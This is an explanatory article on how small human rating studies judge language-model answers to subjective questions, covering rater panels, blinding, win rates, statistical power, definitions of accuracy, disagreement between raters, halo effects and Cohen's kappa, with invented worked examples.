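# Small user studies of subjective answers from language models: who rates them, whether raters prefer what is accurate, and what the results can show

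## How a small rating study works

In a rating study, people read answers written by language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and either score the answers or pick the ones they prefer. Researchers use these studies mostly for questions with no single right answer, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre or how to tell a business partner that you want out. The people who score or compare answers are called raters, and together they make up the study's panel. A question type is a group of questions whose results the researchers report together, such as factual questions or questions of opinion. The studies tend to be small, with fewer than about a hundred raters and a few dozen questions of each type.

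### Why people do the judging

A computer can mark the answers when each question has one correct answer. Researchers call a fixed set of such questions a benchmark. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) point out in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* that benchmarks make comparison objective but do not fully capture whether an answer suits the situation or is useful in practice. On a question of judgement, two answers can recommend opposite things and both be good.

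One way round this is to have an expert write a model answer and let software measure how closely each system's text resembles it. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, put this to the test. They asked 47 people to score how faithfully answers from ten language models matched an expert-approved reference, and computed automatic similarity measures for the same answers. The automatic measures explained less than 2% of the variation in the human scores. (The raters were scoring closeness to one particular reference, not correctness, so a sound answer that took another line could still do badly.)

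Another common way to rate answers is to have a second language model judge them. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers by hand, all on longer generated texts, and found that about half used a machine judge. Researchers check machine judges by comparing their verdicts with people's, so a weak human study can also undermine later results from a judge that was checked against it.

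### From questions to averages

A small rating study starts with choosing questions, and that choice limits what the results can show. *The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications* (Abeysinghe and Circi, 2024) tested a chatbot that answers questions about education reports. One of the evaluators wrote 40 questions, spread over the levels of a classroom scheme that runs from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument. Raters preferred the chatbot's answers 47% of the time overall, but 100% of the time on "understand" questions and never on "apply" questions. Those two extremes are unreliable because there were so few questions at each level and only a handful of raters, but they suggest that the levels might differ, which the overall figure does not show.

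Next, the researchers put each question to each system in the same words. Aledhari and colleagues used the models' ordinary websites because that is what the public sees, though this gave them less control over the settings. A model may answer differently if asked again, so one answer per question is only a sample of what the system does. Researchers then usually tidy the texts. *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, a comparison of three models on blood test reports, reduced every answer to plain text, removed the model names and deleted the working notes that were visible in one model's answers. A drawback is that tidying removes headings and bullet points, which readers outside the study see and may like.

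Many studies recruit raters through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) recruited 50 fluent English speakers there, all with approval ratings of at least 95%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) recruited twelve people, who read about the study, gave consent, studied the instructions and did a practice item before starting. The task took about 20 minutes and paid £3. The researchers excluded anyone who failed the attention checks, which are items designed to catch people who are not reading. Specialist panels are smaller and get more preparation. The four evaluators in the blood test study repeated a training exercise on 20 reports until they agreed closely enough. This training makes sense for blood counts, but on a question of opinion it could teach raters to share a view they did not hold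 when they arrived.

Raters may not see the instructions, even when these are carefully written. Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, watched 20 people use rating pages and found that most struggled to find the task instructions and the definitions of what they were scoring. The definitions were behind a small icon, and people who clicked on it instead of hovering were sent back to the top of the page. A rater who never finds the definition of "honesty" scores their own idea of it. Readers of published studies can seldom check whether this happened. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to audit 2,667 rating and labelling tasks in papers on language technology. The papers mentioned rater training for 18.7% of the tasks and released guidelines for 34.1%. Some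 researchers may have trained their raters without mentioning it.

Raters should not know which system wrote each answer, a practice called blinding, because knowing the source can affect their ratings. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated documents as more correct when they were labeled as human-written. They generally preferred the longer of two documents, but they rated it below the shorter one when the longer was labeled as AI-written and the shorter as human-written.

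Raters who use chatbots every day may recognise a model's style even when its answers are unlabelled. Few researchers check for this, but in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, three orthodontists had to guess, after scoring, which of three models had written each of 30 answers. They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. The researchers concluded that the blinding had held, which seems roughly fair, though all three raters did better than chance.

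Order also matters because people may favour the answer they read first or last. To address this, researchers can have a computer randomise which answer appears on the left and the order of the questions. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study in which people rated AI output on workplace tasks, part of the data came without random ordering, so the researchers had to estimate the effect of position and adjust those ratings afterwards. Randomising at the start is easier and relies on fewer assumptions. It also makes it harder for raters to learn one system's patterns, which was one of the reasons for shuffling in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*.

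The last step is to average the scores, which involves choices that can affect the result. In *QoNext*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) had more than 70 raters score answers to 54 questions from 1 to 5. Some people give fives freely and others almost never do, so the researchers replaced each score *x* with (*x* − *m*)/*s*, where *m* is that rater's average score and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely that rater's scores spread. For example, a 5 from a generous rater with an average of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8 would become +1, as would a 3 from a severe rater with an average of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The researchers then removed raters with extreme scores and raters whose rankings had little relation to the group's, which excluded 594 of the 15,768 ratings, and averaged the rest.

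One study excluded raters whose ratings differed greatly from everyone else's. Its answers contained deliberate errors, so those raters had probably not been paying attention. On questions of opinion, such raters may simply disagree, and excluding them would make the panel look more united than it was.

### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

Rating studies have no standard format. In 26% of the papers Mei and colleagues read, raters gave a yes-or-no judgement; in 22% they chose between two answers; in 22% they used a Likert scale (typically five steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree"); and in 21% they gave a number. Some papers used more than one format.

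Scoring answers one at a time has the advantage that the researchers learn how good each one is. If both systems are dreadful, both get low marks. Raters can also score several qualities separately, and this is what Abeysinghe and Circi found useful: the 47% preference figure gave them no clue what to fix, whereas separate marks for correctness, clarity and so on did. The drawbacks are old and well known. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, passes on the complaints that rating scales are unintuitive, that raters agree poorly when using them, and that most of the usual statistics do not suit them. (The step from 2 to 3 need not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5, yet an average treats the two as equal.)

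In a comparison, a rater chooses between two answers to the same question. A system's win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer its answer. Raters prefer an answer if they would rather have it, or rather give it to someone else, for whatever reason. Comparing answers is easier than scoring them, and according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) it often produces more agreement between raters. It also removes the problem of some raters scoring more severely than others, since a severe rater is severe about both answers.

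However, comparisons don't show how good either system is on its own. A system can win 80% of its comparisons with poor answers if its rival's are slightly worse. Comparisons may also give more weight to surface features, such as length or a confident tone, which a reader can see without checking the content. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that assertive or wordy answers swayed verdicts more when the judge chose between two answers than when it scored each one separately. Those judges were language models, so the result is only a reason to test for the same effect in people.

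It is less clear how much the format changes the final ranking. One experiment covered in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* found that scoring and ranking put systems in very similar orders, so the format may not matter much to researchers who only want the order. A study can also collect both an overall choice and more detailed judgements. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of computer speech in Indian languages, raters first made an overall choice between two recordings, then judged the same recordings on six specific qualities. The software locked the overall choice before the second step to keep the detailed judgements from influencing it.

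A comparison needs a rule for raters who cannot decide. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) used forced choice, which makes raters pick an answer anyway. This captures slight preferences that a "no difference" option would hide, but it also records random picks as preferences. If ties are allowed, researchers must decide how to count them. Suppose ten raters compare two answers, and four prefer A, two prefer B and four call it a tie. A's win rate is 67% if the researchers drop the ties and 60% if they count each tie as half a win. The speech study allowed two kinds of tie, "Both Good" and "Both Bad", which gave a little information about how good raters found the answers overall, something comparisons otherwise lack.

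### An invented study

In a hypothetical study, 60 raters compare two systems, A and B, on 90 questions: 30 factual, 30 of professional judgement and 30 of opinion. Each rater sees 15 questions, five of each type, with the two systems' answers side by side, unlabelled and in random order, and must choose the answer they would rather have received.

That gives 60 × 15 = 900 comparisons, or 300 for each question type. A computer assigns the questions so that each one goes to exactly ten raters and no rater sees more than a sixth of them. Aledhari and colleagues instead had everyone judge everything, which meant 620 answers per person, more than most volunteers will tolerate.

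Sixty people is an ordinary number for a study of this kind, even a large one. *Aligning to Illusions* had 50 raters with 20 comparisons each. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026), a review of 45 studies of tools that help people track their moods, found that 42.2% of them had between 11 and 25 participants and another 17.8% had ten or fewer. In health care, Yang and colleagues found that most panels had five people or fewer, and the median panel in the papers that Mei and colleagues read had three.

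Suppose that on the opinion questions the raters prefer A's answer in 165 of the 300 comparisons, a win rate of 55%. Researchers use four terms when discussing whether such a result reflects a real preference or luck.

The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if the study were repeated many times with new raters and questions. For a win rate *p* from *n* independent comparisons, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 2.9 percentage points here.

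A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of such repetitions. It extends about two standard errors on either side of the result, here from 49% to 61%.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, if raters had no preference. Here it is about 0.09. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this result is not statistically significant.

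Statistical power is the probability that a study will reach significance if a real preference of a given size exists. With 300 comparisons, the power would be about 93% if the true win rate were 60%, but only about 40% if it were 55%.

Calculating all of these figures as if the 300 comparisons were independent makes the study look more precise than it is, because each question appears ten times and each rater five times.

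Researchers can calculate a study's power before they recruit anyone, and the calculation is quick with free software. For *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), an experiment on when an AI assistant should offer help unasked, the calculation gave a minimum of 27 participants for 80% power to detect a medium-sized effect, and 32 took part. Mei and colleagues found no paper among their 284 that had used a power calculation to choose its sample size.

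### Four claims

Suppose the result had been clearer and A had won 65% of the comparisons on opinion questions. People might then say any of the following:

1. These raters preferred A's answers to these questions.
2. Similar raters would prefer A's answers to similar questions.
3. A's answers are more accurate, meaning that more of their checkable statements are true.
4. People are better off using A.

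Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it.

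## What can count as a correct answer to a subjective question

People use the word "subjective" for at least four kinds of question, and whether one system can answer a subjective question more accurately than another depends on which kind it is.

### Four kinds of question

A question of taste asks what someone likes or would enjoy. In a value dispute, people can agree on all the facts and still disagree, because they care about different things. No formula can answer a question of professional judgement, but people with the right training can explain why some answers are better than others. Other questions are too vague, but would have a good answer if the person asking said more.

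The table gives an example of each kind, with a short invented answer. A reader could check the statements in italics.

| Kind of question | Example | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift? | Silver looks more modern. *It costs less than the same weight of gold*, though *it tarnishes*. |
| Value dispute | Should the government tax carbon emissions? | Yes. *Sweden has done so since 1991*, and people who pollute ought to pay for the harm. |
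| Professional judgement | Should we build a business on this patent for a moisture sensor? | Probably not. *The patent expires in four years* and *two firms already sell similar sensors*. Your advantage over them is too small. |
| Too vague | Is coffee good for you? | Yes, for most people. *It contains antioxidants* and *the caffeine makes people more alert*. |

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on making long answers more factual, includes rules for deciding which statements are checkable. A claim that uses a word like "suitable" is checkable if it ties the word to something objective, such as cost. "Silver is more suitable for a small budget" is therefore checkable, but "silver is more suitable for a gift" is not. By the same rule, "good for most people" would become checkable if the answer named a particular effect on health.

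Many questions belong to more than one kind. The answer to "What is the best team in the league?" depends on which league is meant and on an opinion about what makes a team good. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to sort 3,580 questions from five collections used to test such models. It labelled 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, with some questions in both groups.

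Malaviya and colleagues then supplied the missing details for some of the questions. For the coffee question, they might add that the person has high blood pressure. When both the models and the raters had these details, raters agreed with each other more often, by 3 to 9 percentage points depending on which models they compared. Only the largest of these increases was statistically significant.

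The details also changed which model won. Without them, raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o on 49% of questions and GPT-4o on 40%. With them, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%. However, this reversal happened only when the models had the details too and could write new answers. When raters saw the details but read the original answers, Gemini still led by 51% to 41%. This suggests that GPT-4o was better at using the details, and that the details did little to change how people judged the same text. (Each of these percentages comes from 100 questions at most.)

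### Three standards for judging an answer

One standard is whether the factual parts of an answer are true. Applying it requires a reliable source for each checkable statement and someone who can understand that source. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) automates the process by using a language model to pick out the checkable claims in an answer, leaving out advice, fiction and opinion. The software then searches the web for each claim, and a model decides whether the results support it. When people did this last step by hand for 320 claims, they found support for 55% and contradictions for 3%. They couldn't decide on the other 42%, often because the claim was too general or no search result mentioned part of it. Checking an answer's facts can therefore take much more work than reading and scoring it.

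An answer can also count as correct if it meets the shared standards of a profession. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social role, which the people affected should negotiate, instead of simply following preferences. In the patent example, that role might be business adviser. A good adviser would look for competitors and admit what they did not know, whatever they recommended.

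Researchers who use a professional standard need evidence that the profession has one. They could ask several practitioners to write down their criteria and score the same answers without conferring, then rescore some of them later. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who had scored computer-generated business proposals. When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, though none had moved by more than one point. The reported percentages are multiples of 12.5%, so they may be based on as few as eight scores.

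Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to describe their criteria, and gave the descriptions to a language model that was learning to imitate their scores. For seven of the nine experts, the descriptions made the imitation worse. The researchers suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they cannot put into words, and that a single expert standard may not always exist. But the experts described their criteria after scoring, and the researchers tried only one fairly small model. Even if experts disagree about which proposal is best, they may agree about which ones are hopeless, and a standard that only rules out bad answers is still useful.

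The third standard compares answers with the spread of opinion in a population. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes two ways to do this. In Overton pluralism, an answer presents the whole range of reasonable views. In distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as the population does. If 60% of a country favoured a carbon tax, the model's answers would favour one 60% of the time. This would represent the country well over thousands of conversations, but each person would see only one side.

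*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for how much of the range an answer covers:

coverage = |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*H*|

Here *H* is the set of views that people support or find defensible, *M* is the set of views in the answer, and the bars mean the number of views in a set. Suppose people hold five views on carbon taxes, and an answer presents three of them plus one that nobody holds. Its coverage is 3/5, or 60%. The fourth view does not lower this figure, so researchers also need to check that people hold each view in an answer.

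Either version requires a survey of the population, which usually takes more people than a small rating study has. Someone must also decide which views are defensible, and another person might choose different ones.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, used a related standard for value disputes. They asked 7,434 people in the United States for their positions on political issues and whether they approved of AI answers about them. They first excluded any answer if another pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. From the rest, they chose the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. This was most often an answer with a short paragraph for each side. On average, the two sides' approval of these balanced answers differed by less than 5%, and was less than 10% below their approval of answers that took their own side.

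People who disagree about a policy can still agree on what a good answer about it looks like. But a standard based on their agreement measures approval, and both sides might approve of an answer that contains a made-up statistic.

### From "no right answer" to preference

People sometimes argue for measuring only preference as follows:

1. A subjective question has no right answer.
2. Without a right answer, there is no such thing as accuracy.
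3. So the only thing left to measure is which answer people prefer.

Premise 1 is wrong about many vague questions. Whether someone with high blood pressure should cut down on coffee is a medical question, and some answers to it are better supported than others. The premise is also wrong about professional judgement, where a question can have several good answers and still have bad ones. Advisers may disagree about whether to build a business on a patent, but none of them should recommend paying for a licence to one that has expired. For value disputes, the premise is itself disputed, since many philosophers think that moral questions have right answers.

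The premise is most plausible for taste. *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* uses the example of Bob, who says that aubergines are tasty, and Margaret, who says that they are not. They seem to disagree, yet neither seems to have made a mistake. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement, and they argue about whether it is really possible. (One alternative is that Bob and Margaret are each describing what they like, in which case they don't disagree at all.)

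Premise 2 fails even if premise 1 is true, because accuracy depends on the statements in an answer. "Silver never tarnishes" is false whether or not silver makes a better gift. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), whose data include the necklace question, gives another example, a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". People can differ in taste over which verse is more fun, but a cook could check whether the recipe works.

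Premise 2 is nearly true of some answers. Song and colleagues found only 0.03 checkable claims per sentence in stories written by a language model, or about one per story, since the stories averaged 34 sentences. The figure was 0.92 per sentence for answers to requests from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and 1.71 for answers to questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Researchers can therefore learn something about most answers by checking their accuracy, though rarely everything. An answer could mislead people without a single false statement by listing only the facts that favour a carbon tax.

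Even if an answer to a subjective question contained no facts to check, researchers could still ask whether it met a professional standard or covered the range of opinion.

There is still a good case for judging answers by preference when the question is about taste. If a woman likes the gold necklace more, a jeweller who tells her she is wrong has misunderstood the question. A good answer should satisfy her preference, so her preference measures the answer directly. Checking the facts would reveal little about which necklace she would enjoy wearing, and a survey would only show what other people like.

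This case is strongest when the person judging the answers is the person who asked. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes an example, Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write their own prompts, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". Panel raters usually judge answers to questions that someone else wrote. They can say which answer they would like, which is useful if the researchers want to know about people like them, but they can only guess what the person asking would like.

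People can misjudge answers even to their own questions. Someone who asks a factual question may not know enough to notice that an answer is false. A reader may prefer the livelier of two book recommendations, then find the recommended book dull.

### When a rater could go either way

A rater may think that more than one rating of an answer is defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It can happen because some context is missing, or because the quality that raters are scoring is poorly defined. For example, a rater might think an answer about coffee is "helpful" for a healthy adult but not for someone with a heart condition. If the form allows only one rating, the rater has to pick one, and the researchers never learn that the other seemed just as reasonable.

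This can make two groups with the same views give different scores. Suppose two groups of 20 raters judge whether an answer is helpful. In each group, seven raters think only "yes" is defensible, five think only "no" is, and eight think either would do. When either would do, raters in the first group tend to choose "yes", while those in the second are more likely to choose "no".

| | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Either | "Either" raters who pick "yes" | Total "yes" |
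|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous group | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Cautious group | 7 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 9 of 20 (45%) |

Most of the generous group call the answer helpful and most of the cautious group do not, even though the two groups hold the same views about it.

If 13 raters accepted only "yes" and seven accepted only "no", the result would also be 65%, even though no rater was undecided. In general, the share of raters who say "yes" is *y* + *fb*, where *y* is the share who accept only "yes", *b* is the share who accept either, and *f* is the fraction of those undecided raters who pick "yes". For the generous group, this is 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.65. Researchers see only the total, which many combinations of *y*, *b* and *f* can produce. Guerdan and colleagues proved more generally that researchers can recover the underlying views from forced choices only if the task tells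 raters what to do when several ratings seem right.

A simple remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Both groups would then give seven "yes", five "no" and eight "maybe". Without that instruction, raters might use "maybe" to mean "I don't know". Researchers can also ask raters to tick every rating they find defensible, although this takes more effort.

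The same problem affects comparisons. In the invented study, raters preferred A's answers in 165 of the 300 comparisons on opinion questions. Perhaps they firmly preferred A in 110, firmly preferred B in 110 and would have been happy with either in the remaining 80. If A won 55 of those 80 because its answers were slightly longer, it would have 165 wins even though the firm preferences were evenly split. A "no difference" option would have revealed this.

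It is less clear how much difference this makes in practice. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that relying on forced choices could lead to picking a machine judge that did up to 31% worse than the one their own method picked. But they did not know which ratings the human raters would have found defensible, so they tried a range of assumptions. The results show that the problem could be serious, but not how often real raters find more than one rating defensible.

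### Disagreement as error or as information

When raters disagree, researchers can treat the differences as errors and average them away, or treat them as part of the result.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) lists inattention, fatigue, lack of expertise and unclear instructions among the reasons a rating may not match what the rater really thinks. If there is a right answer and raters make their mistakes independently, combining their ratings helps a lot. For example, if each rater has a 70% chance of being right, the majority of five raters will be right 84% of the time, and the majority of 11 will be right 92% of the time. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem. However, combining ratings does not help in this way if raters tend to make the same mistake. If a confident tone fools most people, a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong answer.

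Other researchers think much of the disagreement is worth keeping. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that some variation reflects real differences between people, which researchers "cannot and should not" eliminate, and that treating it all as error hides the variety of human values. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Zhang and colleagues, who studied two large collections in which several people had judged the same pairs of answers. Among pairs where at least one rater had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which answer was better for 39% in one collection and 24% in the other.

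The researchers then read samples of these disagreements to identify the causes, and often found several for the same pair. The most common was how long the answer should be, which contributed to 38% of the disagreements in one collection and 44% in the other. Unclear requests contributed to 20% and 22%. These look like real differences in what people wanted, though a disagreement about length doesn't show which answer gives better advice. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. Some raters may have missed the error, while others may have noticed it but thought it unimportant. If most raters missed it, averaging their ratings would favour the wrong answer.

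The same set of ratings can contain both error and real differences between raters, and *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) treats the variation that researchers observe as a mixture of the two. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what raters believe the right rating to be from how consistently they express that belief. One way to measure consistency is to ask people to rate some answers twice. If Bob prefers A's answer both times and Margaret prefers B's both times, they probably have different views. If both switch, they may have been guessing, or they may have changed their minds.

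Researchers can also check whether disagreement among raters follows a pattern. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes systematic variation from random variation. If liberal raters consistently prefer one answer about carbon taxes and conservative raters consistently prefer the other, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Researchers can also rewrite the instructions and add missing details. Any disagreement that then disappears probably came from how they set up the task.

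*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends deciding how subjective a task is before choosing how to handle disagreement. For long answers, it may be better to decide this for each part. If raters disagree about whether Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, the researchers should look it up, but if raters disagree about whether polluters ought to pay, the researchers should report how many took each side.

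A single average can hide this kind of split. Suppose that in the invented study, raters divide five to five on two of the opinion questions. On one, all the raters think the two answers are about equally good. On the other, half love A's answer and half find it offensive. A's win rate is 50% on both questions, so the researchers would need to ask how strongly raters felt to tell them apart.

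## Rating accuracy, completeness and clarity

Researchers who want more detail than an overall preference often ask raters to score accuracy, completeness and clarity separately. An answer is accurate if its checkable statements are true, complete if it covers what the question requires, and clear if its intended reader can easily understand it. An accuracy score measures perceived accuracy, which is how accurate the rater judges the answer to be. A rater may miss an error or mark down a true statement.

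### Two bad answers that read well

Take the earlier question of whether to build a business on a patent for a moisture sensor. Suppose the patent expires in four years, two firms already sell similar sensors, and this one is slightly cheaper to make. A good adviser would mention all three facts. Here are two invented answers:

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes. The patent lasts another 14 years, no other firm sells a similar sensor, and yours is cheaper to make." | Poor | Good | Good |
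| "Yes. The patent covers the whole design, farmers buy thousands of these sensors a year, and yours is cheaper to make." | Good | Poor | Good |

The first answer covers all three points but gets two of them wrong. The second is accurate but leaves out the expiry date and the competition. Either could cost someone their savings, and a rater who knew nothing about the patent might give both top marks.

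That rater could catch the first answer's errors by looking up its statements one at a time. This would not work on the second answer, because every statement in it is correct. The rater would have to know, without any hint from the text, that an adviser ought to mention the expiry date. Judging completeness can therefore take more knowledge than judging accuracy.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) uses an easier definition of completeness, which is whether an answer addresses every part of the question. A rater can judge this by reading, but the second answer would pass, because the question was only whether to go ahead.

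Raters need outside knowledge to judge accuracy and completeness, but not to judge clarity, as long as they resemble the intended reader. A patent lawyer already knows the term "prior art", and so is a poor judge of whether an inventor will understand it.

Published definitions of accuracy also vary, so two studies that both report "accuracy" may have measured rather different things. In *The sports nutrition knowledge of large language model (LLM) artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots*, raters scored accuracy by how much of the expected answer was present. The second patent answer has one of the three expected points, so it would get 2 out of 5, labelled "more incorrect than correct", although nothing in it is incorrect. *GPT-based chatbot tools are still unreliable*, a study of advice on infected artificial joints, counted both vague and wrong information against accuracy.

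### Wording the scale

Even with a good definition, raters need to know what each score means. Cherif, Alagna and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of a Customized Peripheral Artery Disease (PAD)-Specific Generative AI Chatbot*, used this scale for accuracy:

1. significant factual problems
2. partially correct
3. mostly correct
4. completely correct

Suppose an answer makes nine true statements and one dangerous mistake about a drug. One careful rater could give it 3 because it is mostly correct, and another could give it 1 because it has a significant factual problem. The upper points of the scale describe how much of the answer is right, while the lowest describes how serious the errors are. A scale based only on seriousness would avoid this, with points such as "no errors", "errors that would not change what the reader does" and "an error that could change what the reader does".

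Other scales combine several criteria in one score. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), a 4 meant that a text was clear and well organised, with few errors, and a 2 meant that it had significant problems with clarity, organisation or accuracy. Raters using this scale have no obvious score to give a text that is well organised but wrong.

### The halo effect

Separate scores may still not be independent. The psychologist Edward Thorndike coined the term "halo effect" for the tendency to let a good impression of one quality raise one's opinion of the others. For example, a rater who enjoys an answer's clear style might give it an extra point for accuracy. A bad impression can lower the other scores in the same way.

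It is hard to prove from scores alone that raters confuse accuracy with clarity. The two scores might also rise and fall together because the systems that write clearly get their facts right. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to change one quality of an answer and keep the others the same.

*Style Over Substance* (2023) compared answers with and without deliberate errors. When paid members of the public judged accuracy, short correct answers scored 963 on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into ratings. Short answers with several major factual errors scored 955. With an eight-point gap, the correct answer would win about 51% of the time. Experts were better at spotting the errors. Fluent writing may have made false statements look true to the public raters, a halo effect, or they may not have known the facts. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that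 confident or complex wording can also make a text seem truer.

One remedy is to have raters judge each criterion in a separate task. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites evidence that this makes the scores less correlated, though it costs more because people have to read everything again. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that asking language models for each score in a separate request halved the halo effect when they graded school essays. This is encouraging but may not carry over to people, who may remember the essay, while a model starts each request afresh. Using different people for each criterion would avoid this problem.

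Scoring aspects of quality separately can also miss differences in overall quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, then asked practising lawyers to judge them in two ways. When the lawyers compared documents in pairs, their verdicts closely matched the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). When they scored documents against detailed checklists, the correlation was only 0.15, and the work took more than twice as long. Halo effects cannot fully explain the low correlation, since lawyers who could see which document was best would presumably have given it higher scores across the checklist. The checklists may have left out what made it better. The intended order may also have depended partly on polish, which is easy to see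 when documents are compared side by side.

### Scores at the top, and what an average assumes

Scores often bunch at the top of the scale, which is known as a ceiling effect. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), people scored summaries for repetition from 1 to 7, and most scores were 7, meaning no repetition. The raters were probably right, because most summaries do not repeat themselves. But when nearly all scores are at one end of the scale, they cannot show which of two good systems is better.

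A summary figure may also hide the few low scores, which can be the most informative. *Initial testing of the College Parent Guide*, a small study of a chatbot that advises parents about student drinking, reported a median accuracy score of 5 out of 5 for one answer and a mean of 4.4. One expert had rated the answer 1, "mostly incorrect". That expert may have misread it or been the only one to notice a mistake.

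Averaging also treats the steps between scores as equal, which they need not be. The study of infected joints scored answers 0 for "insufficient", 5 for "barely sufficient", 10 for "good", 15 for "very good" and 20 for "excellent". An average of those scores counts an improvement from "insufficient" to "barely sufficient" the same as one from "very good" to "excellent", though a surgeon might not value the two equally.

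If the steps between points on a rating scale are unequal, averaging the ratings can favor the wrong system. Suppose system A's four answers score 4, 4, 4 and 1 on the accuracy scale above, while all four of system B's score 3. A has the higher average, 3.25 to 3. Now suppose that a significant factual problem is much worse than a slight imperfection, so that the four points are worth 0, 6, 9 and 10. A's average becomes 7.5 and B's becomes 9. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) gives a general condition under which averaging reverses the true preference. It also cites a count in which 31 of 38 papers treated the steps as equal and only one justified doing so.

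Like a win rate, an average score can hide a split between raters. In an example from *LLM-Rubric* (2025), a 2 ("disagree") and a 4 ("strongly agree") average to a 3 ("agree").

Researchers have argued for nearly a century about whether to average scores like these, and many still do because it is simple. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) argues for ordinal regression instead, which uses the order of the points and estimates the distances between them from the data. A simpler check is to compare the share of each system's scores that reach each point. If A has a larger share of 4s than B, of scores of 3 or above, and of scores of 2 or above, A rates higher however large the steps between points are. If neither system leads at every point, the result depends on the size of the steps, and the researchers should say so.

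### Measuring agreement

If accuracy scores reflect the answers and not just the raters, different raters should give similar scores. The simplest measure is the percentage of answers on which they agree, but this can be high by chance, because two raters who call nearly every answer accurate will usually agree even if they haven't read the answers.

Cohen's kappa is an agreement statistic for two raters that corrects for this:

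κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the raters agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance if each rater gave each score as often as they actually did, but without regard to the answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two raters judge 50 answers:

| | Second rater: accurate | Second rater: inaccurate |
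|---|---|---|
| First rater: accurate | 46 | 2 |
| First rater: inaccurate | 2 | 0 |

They agree on 46 of the 50, so *p*ₒ is 0.92. Each calls 48 answers accurate (96%) and two inaccurate (4%). By chance, both would say "accurate" 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% of the time and "inaccurate" 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.9232. Then

κ = (0.92 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) = −0.0032 / 0.0768 ≈ −0.04

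The raters agree on 92% of the answers, but their kappa is slightly below zero, which means they agree slightly less often than expected by chance. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. If each rater had called half the answers accurate, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

Both figures are right. The raters agreed that most answers were accurate, but they never marked the same answer inaccurate, and the purpose of the study may be to find inaccurate answers. Kappa is also very unstable here. Each rater marked two answers inaccurate, and if they had agreed on just one of them, kappa would have been 0.48.

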